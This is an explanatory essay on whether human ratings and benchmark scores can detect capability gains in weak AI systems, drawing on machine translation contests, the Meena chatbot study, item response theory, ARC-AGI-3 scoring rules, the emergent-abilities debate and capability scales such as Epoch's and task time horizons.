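The speech experiments had no independent measure of how much better one voice was than another. Research on machine translation and chatbots comes closer to having one. In the two best cases, the systems were clearly below human level, automatic scores that didn't depend on judges rose, and people rated the output of both weaker and stronger versions.

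### Yearly contests that could not show progress

Since 2006, researchers have entered translation systems in a yearly contest at a workshop called WMT. From 2007 onwards, judges saw five translations of the same sentence and ranked them from best to worst. That is a sensible way to find a winner, but it can't show whether this year's winner is better than last year's. If every system improved by the same amount, the rankings would stay the same.

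Graham, Baldwin and colleagues raised this problem in *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation* (2012). They contrasted translation with text compression, where anyone can run an old program ten years later and compare the file sizes. In 1966, for example, a US advisory committee reported that machine translations from ten years earlier were more readable than recent ones, but the older systems had translated simple, hand-picked text.

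The judges were also inconsistent. Cohen's kappa between judges fell from 0.44 in 2010 to 0.38 in 2011 and 0.28 in 2012. Kappa between the same judge's repeated judgments of the same translations fell from 0.60 to 0.46 over those years. If people had the most trouble telling weak systems apart, agreement should have risen as translation improved. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because kappa also drops when the competing systems become more alike.

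### Rating 2007 and 2012 on one scale

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, re-evaluated the winning systems of 2007 and 2012 in seven translation directions: from German, French, Spanish and Czech into English, and from English into German, French and Spanish. Online workers rated one translation at a time on a 100-point scale. For fluency, they rated how far they agreed that the text was fluent. For adequacy, they rated how well it expressed the meaning of a human translation shown with it, so they didn't need to know the original language.

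Each batch of 100 translations included 10 that the researchers had deliberately damaged, along with the undamaged versions. The researchers discarded all ratings from any worker who didn't score the damaged ones significantly lower, which removed 42% of the workers rating fluency and 48% of those rating adequacy. Many of those removed were probably clicking carelessly, but an honest reader who couldn't tell a bad translation from a damaged copy of it would have failed too. The results therefore come only from people who had shown they could tell better translations from worse ones, and ordinary readers may notice less.

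The 2012 contest also used harder texts. To correct for this, Graham and colleagues had one current system translate both sets of texts, and treated the difference in its ratings as the difference in difficulty:

gain = (best of 2012 − best of 2007) + (current system on 2007 texts − current system on 2012 texts)

| | Best of 2007 | Best of 2012 | Raw gain | Correction | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
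| Fluency | 53.5 | 58.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| Adequacy | 54.0 | 56.0 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 10.3 |

Without the correction, five years of work on adequacy would have appeared to yield a gain of only 2 points out of 100. Someone who saw only those ratings might have concluded that judges had missed the progress, but the main reason for the small gain was that the texts had become harder.

Graham and colleagues also expressed each worker's ratings in units of that worker's standard deviation, which removes differences in severity. On this scale, the corrected gains were 0.34 for fluency and 0.32 for adequacy, roughly the discriminability between the 2007 and 2012 winners. On equally hard texts, a random rating of the 2012 winner would be higher than a random rating of the 2007 winner about 59% of the time. A reader who saw one sentence from each system could easily miss the improvement. A study with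 about 150 ratings of each system would have an 80% chance of detecting it, and this one had at least 10,000.

### Did the weakest translations improve visibly?

In the adequacy ratings, the translations that started lowest tended to gain the most. If all bad translations looked equally bad to judges, those translations should have gained the least. The last column gives the change in BLEU after the same correction for difficulty. BLEU is an automatic score out of 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

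| Translation | Adequacy in 2007 | Raw gain | Corrected gain | Corrected gain in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 41.7 | 5.7 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| German to English | 46.5 | 3.3 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| French to English | 52.7 | −1.2 | 7.5 | 10.3 |
| English to French | 57.2 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| English to German | 58.3 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| Spanish to English | 59.0 | −3.3 | 7.8 | 11.3 |
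| English to Spanish | 62.5 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 15.7 |

Czech to English started lowest and gained most in both adequacy and fluency, with fluency rising 22.1 points. Judges' adequacy ratings also rose more per point of BLEU for the two weakest language pairs (0.8 and 1.0) than for the others (0.4 to 0.8). On this evidence, judges did not compress their ratings at the low end.

The close agreement between the judges' adequacy ratings and BLEU, an independent measure, depends mostly on the correction. Across the seven rows, the corrected gains in adequacy and BLEU have a correlation of 0.97, but the raw gains have a correlation of only about 0.26. For Czech to English, the raw BLEU score fell by 2.7 points while the judges' ratings rose.

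The correction for Czech is also suspiciously large. The current system had a BLEU score of 52.3 on the 2007 texts and 25.0 on the 2012 texts. Graham and colleagues suggest that harder texts may cause the most trouble for languages that are already hard to translate. The current system may also have learned from the 2007 texts, which had been around for years. It would then have done unusually well on them, and the correction would exaggerate the progress.

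Even without any correction, Czech to English still had the largest gains of the seven, at 9.7 points in fluency and 5.7 in adequacy, and both were statistically significant. The judges evidently noticed a change in the translations that they had rated worst.

English to German is the best candidate for a missed gain. After correction, BLEU rose by 7.5 points, but adequacy rose by only 2.9 and fluency didn't rise at all. However, its 2007 ratings were middling, so this doesn't show judges overlooking progress in an especially weak system. The correction also went wrong for fluency, because the current system's German seemed slightly more fluent on the supposedly harder texts. Graham and colleagues warn against relying on fluency alone, since a translation can read well and still be wrong.

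These systems' average ratings in 2007 ranged from about 41 to 63 out of 100, so none was extremely weak. The study therefore covers improvement from poor to mediocre, but not from gibberish to poor.

### Two missing words

The damaged translations hint at how people read bad text. For the adequacy ratings, Graham and colleagues first deleted two words and compared this method with experts' judgements. In low-quality translations, deleting two words from a long sentence "often made little difference". They eventually deleted four words from sentences of 9 to 15 words, and a fifth of the words from sentences longer than 20.

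Weber's law applied to errors predicts this, since two more errors are less noticeable in a text that is already full of them. But the two words may have carried no meaning in a garbled sentence, so judges may have had no loss of quality to notice. Graham and colleagues mention the result in one sentence, without figures or a comparison with good translations, so it is little more than a reason to run a proper experiment.

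### Rating a chatbot one reply at a time

The second case is Meena, a chatbot that Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues built at Google and described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). They trained many versions that differed in size, design and length of training, and measured each version's perplexity on conversations between people. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The best version of Meena reached 10.2.

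Online workers then chatted with each version for at least 14 turns, knowing that it was a chatbot. For every reply, they decided whether it made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it could answer almost anything. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the average of the two percentages. The best version scored 72%, compared with 86% for company volunteers talking to each other.

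The judges did not know each version's perplexity, but their SSA ratings rose as perplexity fell. A straight line accounted for 93% of the variation between versions (R² = 0.93). The result was almost the same (0.94) when workers judged replies to a fixed set of conversations instead of chatting freely. When Adiwardana and colleagues tested the best version seven times, its score in free conversation had a standard deviation of only 1 point.

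That is good evidence that judges notice gains below human level, but it doesn't rule out a flat stretch at the weak end. Adiwardana and colleagues call the trend close to linear, but R² is a poor test of whether a line is straight. Suppose eight versions had these scores:

| Perplexity | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 41% | 42% | 44% | 48% | 54% | 60% | 66% | 72% |

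The first improvement adds 1 point and the last adds 6, which is the compression expected if the claim is true. A straight line fitted to these invented scores would still have an R² of 0.96.

The answer also depends on the unit used to measure capability. A 10% cut in perplexity is a drop of 1.7 for a model at 17, but only 1 for a model at 10. If SSA is really linear in perplexity, the same percentage cut raises the weaker model's SSA 1.7 times as much. Someone who measured capability this way would then conclude that judges were *more* sensitive to gains in weak versions.

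Judges also noticed improvements that perplexity doesn't measure. Having Meena generate 20 candidate replies and pick the most likely one, instead of generating only one, raised SSA by about 10 points. Further changes to how it chose replies and a rule against repeating itself raised the score from 72% to 79%. None of these changes altered the underlying model's ability to predict text, which is what perplexity measures.

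### A bot that says "ok"

Adiwardana and colleagues also built a bot that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Judges marked 70% of its replies as sensible. DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft that could hold a rough conversation, scored 62%.

| | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" bot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |

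The judges answered the question they were given, and "I don't know" is often a sensible reply, so it would be unfair to blame them for the first column. But a developer who relied on that question alone would have concluded that DialoGPT was worse than a two-line program. Adding the question about specificity put the two in the right order, though the judges were no more perceptive than before.

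Raters agreed less on the second question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30 for specificity and 0.42 for sensibleness across the versions of Meena. Adiwardana and colleagues accepted some extra noise to get a question that detected the improvement, and averaging over hundreds of replies removed most of that noise.

### Can people tell bad from very bad?

The Meena and translation studies compare whole systems, but ratings of single sentences can show how people treat the worst output. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) collected 2,460 sentences from three programs that turn facts about restaurants and hotels into English. Three online workers rated each sentence from 1 to 6, and the researchers compared the median rating with automatic scores, most of which count words shared with human-written sentences.

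Among sentences marked 1 or 2 for informativeness, the correlation between the workers' marks and the automatic scores was between 0.3 and 0.5. Among all the others, it barely reached 0.2. A moderate correlation is notable in a group with only two possible marks, because so narrow a range leaves little room for one to appear. The workers must have been separating bad sentences from very bad ones, at least roughly, or the correlation would have been about zero.

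The automatic scores are least reliable on good sentences, because there are many good ways to say the same thing. One program wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello". The workers gave it a 6, but its overlap score was very low because the human had worded it differently. The bad group was also small, at no more than 7% of the sentences. So the results don't show that people judge bad sentences better than good ones.

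Some differences between bad outputs disappeared in the ratings. One program produced "i but i but i but" over and over. Another described "a restaurant on the riverside called located at the riverside and at is". Both got a 1. Novikova and colleagues thought the first was clearly worse, and the second at least mentions a restaurant, but workers who agreed could not mark the first any lower.

### Ratings of larger and smaller models

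More recent studies compare models from one family that differ mainly in size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Larger models in a family usually do better on tests with fixed answers, so size is a rough measure of capability that doesn't depend on anyone judging the models' output.

Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*, asked four Llama 3 models, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, to rewrite difficult sentences in simpler English. Three language-technology experts rated 80 of the results on a five-point scale. The average rating rose with each increase in model size, including from 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the rank correlation between rating and size was 0.76. The smallest model's mistakes could be subtle. Given a sentence saying that payment systems in chemical plants need protection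 from hackers, it wrote that payment systems help to keep important things safe, which is fluent and simple but close to the opposite of the original meaning.

Liu and colleagues' raters also agreed with one another far more than raters in older studies did. Their intraclass correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.05 to 0.21 for an older set of simplifications, many of them by much weaker systems. Expert raters and clearer instructions probably account for much of the improvement, though people may also disagree more about weak output. When Liu and colleagues had AI models rate the older set, the models agreed with one another well (0.64 to 0.67). Unless the models all shared the same mistakes, the older output contained consistent differences that raters could have noticed.

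Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger study, *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, but it also had only four models. They paid 2,104 people to compare Llama 2 chatbots of four sizes with GPT-3.5 across more than 13,000 conversations. People's preferences rose and fell with scores on most of 160 automatic tests. The exceptions were help with language and open questions, where preferences had no consistent relation to most of the tests, and safety, where the relation was negative. Two unrelated measures will put four models in the same order one time in 24, so any single correlation in the study is weak evidence.

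Neither study includes a very weak model. Even the smallest Llama model writes grammatical English, which few systems could do when Yudkowsky described AI gradually passing the level of a mouse and then a chimpanzee.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, tested weaker systems. They asked 12 text generators for passages on no particular subject. Most of the generators were diffusion models, which start from noise and refine a whole passage at once. The passages wander badly. Nine people compared pairs of 35-word openings, and Franca and Tong turned 300 of these choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The best generator rated 279 points above the worst, so people would prefer it about 83% of the time. With so few comparisons, only the broad groups in the ranking are reliable, but people clearly didn't find all the generators equally bad.

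The human judges also rated two of the generators above human writing. All four AI models that Franca and Tong used as judges ranked the human writing first. Thirty-five words may be too few for a reader to notice that a passage has no point.

One of those AI judges, MiniMax-M3, behaved as people do in Yudkowsky's story. It often declared both passages poor and called a tie. It rated one of the best generators (1488) almost the same as a program that recited the 400 most common words in order (1483). Another AI judge, Nemotron, put more than 1,100 points between those two. Elo scales differ between judges, but the other two AI judges also ranked the word list far below the generator. The texts differed in ways the other judges could detect, and MiniMax-M3 missed the difference by answering "both poor". Human judges might do the same if they had that option, but Franca and Tong never showed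 them the word list.

### What the question adds

A developer could miss a gain with one rating method and find it with another, even using judges from the same pool. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tested five ways of rating chatbots and found that none was best overall. Choosing between two replies at each turn worked well for models trained on different data. Comparing whole conversations worked better for patterns that emerged slowly, such as the length of replies. Rating one model at a time worked well for models that differed only in size.

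Improvements among weak systems may not show up in measures of usefulness or effect, even when readers are perceptive. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) measured how far short political messages by 24 language models moved Americans' opinions. They also scored each model out of 3 for writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. The estimated effect was zero for models that scored 2 or less and rose steeply between 2.5 and 3.

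Plotted that way, the results seem to fit the claim about weak systems closely, but they seem to show the opposite when plotted against the number of parameters. Each doubling in size added about 0.9 percentage points of persuasion, so going from 1 to 2 billion parameters helped as much as going from 150 to 300 billion. In any case, nobody asked these readers which messages were better, and they could have noticed that one argument was less confused than another without being persuaded by either.

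Turing test verdicts have a similar problem, because a program gets no credit unless it fools the judge for a whole conversation. The questions about Meena are easier to pass. In free conversation, judges found 57% of DialoGPT's replies sensible, compared with 68% of those from Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and 97% of those from people. In the pass-or-fail model described earlier, discriminability per unit of ability is 0.50 when 57% of replies pass and 0.17 when 97% do, so judges' answers to this question should separate weak chatbots about three times as well as nearly human ones.

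Adiwardana and colleagues asked judges whether single replies were "human-like". Across several chatbots and people, the answers correlated closely with Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) scores, with an R² of 0.96, so the word "human" isn't what makes judges miss improvements. Judging one reply at a time gave a weak chatbot many chances to earn partial credit.

Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, reviewed two decades of research on evaluating generated text and concluded that the usual methods detect gains in fluency to some extent but are poor at catching faults in content. Once systems improve enough that nearly every reply makes sense, asking whether a reply makes sense no longer helps judges tell them apart. Judges then need to check whether replies are true, which takes more knowledge and time than noticing a garbled sentence.

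## Can the test hide a gain that the judge would have seen?

A question can't separate weak systems if almost every system fails it, or good systems if almost every system passes it. This applies to tests with fixed answers as much as to ratings. A chart of test scores can therefore stay flat for a long time and then rise suddenly, even when no human judges the answers. Yudkowsky blamed this pattern on human perception. People who follow AI through such charts may conclude that weak systems aren't improving, when they could have seen the improvement by reading the systems' answers.

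### Gains that score almost nothing

Item response theory, the family of models that includes the many-facet Rasch model, puts a number on this. In its two-parameter version, the chance that a test-taker of ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a test-taker gets the question right half the time. The discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability around that point.

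Suppose every question on a test has a = 2 and b = 0. The last column gives roughly how many questions each of two systems must answer for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, under the assumptions used earlier for ratings.

| Gain in ability | Rise in score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| From −3 to −2 | 0.2% to 1.8% | 650 |
| From −0.5 to 0.5 | 27% to 73% | 15 |
| From 2 to 3 | 98.2% to 99.8% | 650 |

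All three gains are one unit of ability, but the first barely changes the test score because of a floor effect. On a test of 100 such questions, there is a 13% chance that both weak systems score zero.

Psychologists call a²P(1 − P) a question's information. It is the square of the discriminability per unit of capability defined earlier, with a test question in place of a judge. For these questions, information is 1 at θ = 0 but 0.027 at θ = −2.5, so a tester needs about 38 times as many questions to measure the weaker system as precisely as the stronger one.

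Guessing makes the floor much worse. If each question has four options and a system guesses when it doesn't know the answer, the weak pair score about 25.2% and 26.3%. The difference is now smaller and lucky guesses add noise, so detecting it takes about 22,000 questions.

The last row of the table shows that this problem is not limited to weak systems. A test loses sensitivity when its questions are far too hard or far too easy for the systems taking it. With easier questions (b = −2.5), an increase in ability from −3 to −2 would raise the score from 27% to 73%.

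Most research on tests that stop distinguishing between systems concerns the strongest systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare language models. On 29 of them, the five best models scored so close together that the benchmark could barely separate them. Akhtar and colleagues call this "saturation" if the scores are near the highest achievable and "stagnation" if they are lower.

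Their index can't distinguish the two, because it depends mainly on the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the uncertainty in that gap. It also treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, to stop very large tests from dominating the results. If the best model got 200 of the 10,000 questions right and the fifth got 100, the test would score as highly saturated, even though the gap would be far larger than chance could explain and the best model would have missed 98% of the questions.

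### Joining easy tests to hard ones

One remedy is to combine tests of different difficulty. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and at Google DeepMind did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the same S-shaped curve, but with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

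C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all 1,324 known scores. Most models have taken only a few of the tests, but the tests have models in common. If many models have taken both an easy test and a harder one, their scores show how much the two tests differ in difficulty, so a model that has taken only the easy test can still be placed on the same scale.

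Ho and colleagues give an example of the problem this solves. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, some at research level. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. FrontierMath scores alone would show no progress, but someone who read a page written by each model would probably notice some.

On the joint scale, the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year since 2023 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), and the trend is roughly a straight line. The method doesn't force this, because its equation contains no dates. When Ho and colleagues looked for a bend, they found one in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. The speed-up may be real, since models trained to reason step by step arrived later that year, or it may be an artefact of new reasoning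 tests that separate those models unusually sharply. The same search also gave a false positive in 38% of simulated histories with no acceleration.

The scale is least reliable for the systems that matter most here. Ho and colleagues left data from before 2023 out of the main analysis because they are so sparse. Adding them lowers the growth rate to 0.42 units a year. Floor effects also interfere with the calibration, because the method tends to overestimate how hard a new benchmark is when nearly every model fails it.

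Ho and colleagues remark that many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even though the later step was larger on the scale (about 1.0 units, compared with 0.6). If people systematically missed gains in weaker systems, the earlier step should have impressed them less than the later one. This is weak evidence, since Ho and colleagues cite no survey and warn that the estimate for GPT-3 is shaky. They also suggest that GPT-5 seemed a smaller step because so many notable models had come out between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

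### A floor made by the scoring rule

A test can have a floor even if its easiest questions are easy. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists scores from 0.10% to 0.50% for four leading models at its release in March.

For each level that a system completes, its score is

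(human actions / system's actions)²

up to a cap slightly above human efficiency. The human figure comes from a middle-ranked player among those who finished the level. To save money, the official test also stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions. Here is what happens to a system that keeps halving the number of actions it needs:

| Actions needed, relative to the human player | Score for the level |
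|---|---|
| 12 times | 0% (stopped early) |
| 6 times | 0% (stopped early) |
| 3 times | 11% |
| 1.5 times | 44% |

The first halving of the number of actions adds nothing to the score, and the last adds 33 points. The designers squared the ratio because a system that took twice as many actions as a person would otherwise get half marks, and they wanted a clearer separation between nearly human and plainly worse play. They call the effect of stopping early negligible, and it is for the total score. But it matters when comparing two weak systems, because a system that needs six times the human actions gets the same zero as one that never finishes.

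Later levels also count for more, so the first of five levels is worth only a fifteenth of a game's score. A system that finished the first level of every game but took four times as many actions as the human player would score 0.4%. A system that matched the human player on the first level of three or four games out of 55 and finished nothing else would get the same score, although anyone watching could tell that the two systems play quite differently.

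Scores then rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, ARC Prize's results page, which mixes test setups, listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

Some of that progress was probably under way while the scores were still near zero. ARC Prize also lists each model's score on an older test, ARC-AGI-2, in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few example grids:

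| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 52.6% | 0.32% |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.1% | 2.11% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |

The first three models differ by 29 points on the older test and by about 2 on the newer one. The next model is only 2 points better on the older test but scores 70 points higher on the newer one. A floor effect would produce the small differences among the first three models on the newer test, but the 70-point jump is too abrupt for a floor effect alone. The tests also measure different skills, and Grok 4.7 scored lower than Grok 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2 but five times as high on ARC-AGI-3. Differences between test setups also matter a great deal.

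### What the people who knew the model expected

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score puzzled the company's staff, because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. The staff found that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When they kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, the score tripled. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

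This is the clearest case of people seeing an ability that a test had missed. These people developed the model and had a commercial reason to distrust a low score, but the replay supports their judgment.

According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup, without company-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. It has good reason to be wary of custom setups. In one early trial, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers added software tailored to a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. A high score may therefore partly measure the skill of whoever wrote the software. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard of a related competition with an open-source model on a single graphics card.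 The system kept files of confirmed rules and failed guesses about each game, and Frieder credits the result to many such choices together rather than to any single one.

The setup can also change a system's score enough to hide a gain. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, the model scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning, it scored 98.4% and 98.6%. The extra effort added 24 points on the standard setup but almost nothing with the adapter, where the scores were already near the ceiling.

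A score near zero doesn't always conceal progress, though. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, barely rose through years of larger language models, then climbed with the first reasoning models in late 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that the earlier models couldn't adapt to unfamiliar problems, however much text they had learned from. If so, the flat scores were accurate for that skill, even though the same models were improving at nearly everything else. Only an easier test of the same skill can show whether the models made no progress or the original test was too hard to detect it.

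### Did abilities emerge, or did the marking change?

Researchers had a version of this argument about language models in general. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted them.

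Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits, a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the answer counts only if all ten are right. If the errors are independent, the score is p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the score from 0.1% to 0.6%, but raising p from 0.85 to 0.95 lifts the score from 20% to 60%. The model's accuracy on each digit may therefore improve steadily while its score stays almost flat and then rises sharply.

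"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of score can hide gradual gains, using arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-3 family. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. Even the small models did better than chance under all-or-nothing marking when they were given many more questions. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities came from just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other the right choice from a list. The paper also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by using a harsh enough score.

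A person reading the answers can see improvements that all-or-nothing scoring misses. If the right answer is 4,188, a reader can tell that 4,183 is better than 97, even though both are marked wrong. That improvement may not have any practical value, since either number would make an invoice wrong.

Later work supports part of the 2023 argument and limits the rest. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, by Hu and colleagues, had small models attempt each problem a huge number of times, until one attempt passed. The success rates were tiny but rose consistently with model size. Ordinary tests were too coarse to show this rise, which fits the idea that a test has a floor below which gains don't register.

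In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction passed a certain threshold. This remained true when they replaced all-or-nothing marks with a continuous score, so marking alone can't explain it.

On a multiple-choice test, a model can become more confident in the right option and still choose wrongly because its confidence in a particular wrong option has also grown. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, by Schaeffer and other colleagues, traces much of the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to this. So the scoring rule produces some sudden gains, but researchers can't assume it produces all of them.

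### Where do people belong on the scale?

To test whether judges miss gains below human level, researchers need to know where human level is. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to locate it on the Epoch scale by treating groups of people as if they were models. It added human scores from published studies to the AI scores and refitted the scale, using mainly technical and scientific tests.

| Who took the tests | Place on the scale | When the best models passed them |
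|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Several experts working together | 2.97 | not by the time of the study |
| Top performer | 4.53 | not by the time of the study |

If these dates are roughly right, nearly all of the steady growth since 2023 was above the average person's level on such tests. The record is then of little help with systems well below that level, though it covers systems below expert level.

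The groups are looser than their names suggest. No person or group took all the tests, and most of the groups are based on two to four scores. The skilled generalists are people with or working towards doctorates who answered science questions outside their field, one computer science student who took a mathematics test, students who used unfamiliar software, and some qualified annotators who did school arithmetic. The top performer combines a champion at a geography game with a winner of three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

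People can score at the floor of a test too. The generalists scored 21.9% on the four-option science questions, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. That result puts an upper limit on how much they knew about those subjects, but it couldn't distinguish them from a group who knew even less.

A more basic problem appeared when the Lab included tests of common sense, which put the average human above both the generalists and the experts. Machines have historically done badly on common-sense questions, so the method gives a lot of credit for answering them, and only ordinary volunteers had answered many of them. Adding invented scores to fill the gaps moved most of the expert groups back above the average human. The Lab therefore blames missing data, though it also doubts that one scale can measure both people and machines. A person who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can almost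 certainly answer a simple question about time or space, but a model that can solve the same problem may not be able to.

ARC-AGI-3 avoids part of this problem by having people play the same games as the models. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it, so the statement that humans can solve every game doesn't mean that a typical person can. GPT-6 Astra's result is easier to interpret because it compares the model with the median tested human. The model used fewer actions on 96% of levels.

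### Stretching the scale

Even if researchers had plenty of data and had placed every system and group of people on one scale, they would still face the objection that the distances on it come from the statistical model's assumptions. Test results can show that B is better than A and that D is better than C, but whether the two gaps are equal depends on the curve the researchers chose.

Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well as the S-shaped curve. On the S-shaped curve, a rise from 1% to 2% on a benchmark represents about 18 times as much capability as a rise from 50% to 51%, while on the straight line the two rises are equal. The choice of curve matters less when each model has also taken tests of about the right difficulty, because the two curves nearly agree for mid-range scores, but there may be no such tests for the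 weakest models.

We can also stretch the ability scale directly. Let the new ability be exp(θ) or exp(2θ) and rewrite the formula for P to match. Every predicted score stays the same, so no test result could favour one version over another. But the sensitivity of the test in the first example changes completely:

| Ability scale | Points of score per unit of ability, weak systems | Points per unit, middling systems |
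|---|---|---|
| θ | 1.6 | 46 |
| exp(θ) | 18 | 44 |
| exp(2θ) | 98 | 20 |

All three rows use the same systems, questions and scores. On the original scale, the test is about 30 times less sensitive to the gain between the weak systems. On the second scale, it is less sensitive by a factor of under 3, and on the third, it is about 5 times more sensitive.

This is a serious problem for the claim that judges miss gains in weak systems, because the same stretching works on judges' ratings. A critic can always propose a scale on which the compression disappears. The third scale is a reasonable one, since exp(2θ) is the odds of a right answer on these questions. To claim that judges are less sensitive to gains in weak systems, we have to define what makes two gains equal and justify that definition.

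### Prediction loss or working time?

One candidate is prediction loss, the logarithm of perplexity. It has no floor in the usual sense, because it can separate two models that would both write gibberish. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 500 scores measurably better than one that gives it 1 in 1,000. Nobody has to judge the output, and the measure covers both very weak and very strong models.

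But equal drops in loss don't always make the same difference to a reader. Early on, models may improve mostly at predicting common words and punctuation, and later at predicting the step that the rest of an argument depends on. The results of Du and colleagues suggest that some drops change nothing a test can detect, while others take a model past a threshold. Loss also doesn't capture improvements that don't affect text prediction, such as Meena's better way of choosing replies, which judges did notice.

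Another candidate is the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people on tasks, mostly in software, and asked how long the tasks could get before a model's success rate dropped to 50%. The unit means something outside the test, since an hour of skilled work is worth an hour's pay. Ho and colleagues found that a model's place on the Epoch scale predicts its time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85):

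time horizon in minutes ≈ exp(3.69C − 4.58)

So a fixed step on the Epoch scale multiplies the time horizon by a fixed amount. Applying the formula to their estimates for three GPT models gives only rough figures, because the estimates come from a slightly different fit, but the contrast is large:

| Step | Gain on the Epoch scale | Time horizon before and after | Gain in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
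| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 4 minutes | about 4 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 1.0 | 4 to 156 minutes | about 150 |

The earlier step was more than half the size of the later one on the Epoch scale but about a fortieth of the size in minutes of work, so how much an observer missed by overlooking it depends on the measure. An employer deciding whether to buy the system has good reason to count minutes. Someone trying to predict the next model should probably count doublings, because the time horizon has grown by a fairly steady multiple each year, and the early doublings were a warning of the later ones.

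Time horizons have their own weaknesses at the bottom of the range. When a task takes a person only a few seconds, much of that time is spent reading the question, and the weakest systems can't complete even those tasks. The times also depend on who is being timed, since a novice might need a day for a task an expert finishes in an hour.

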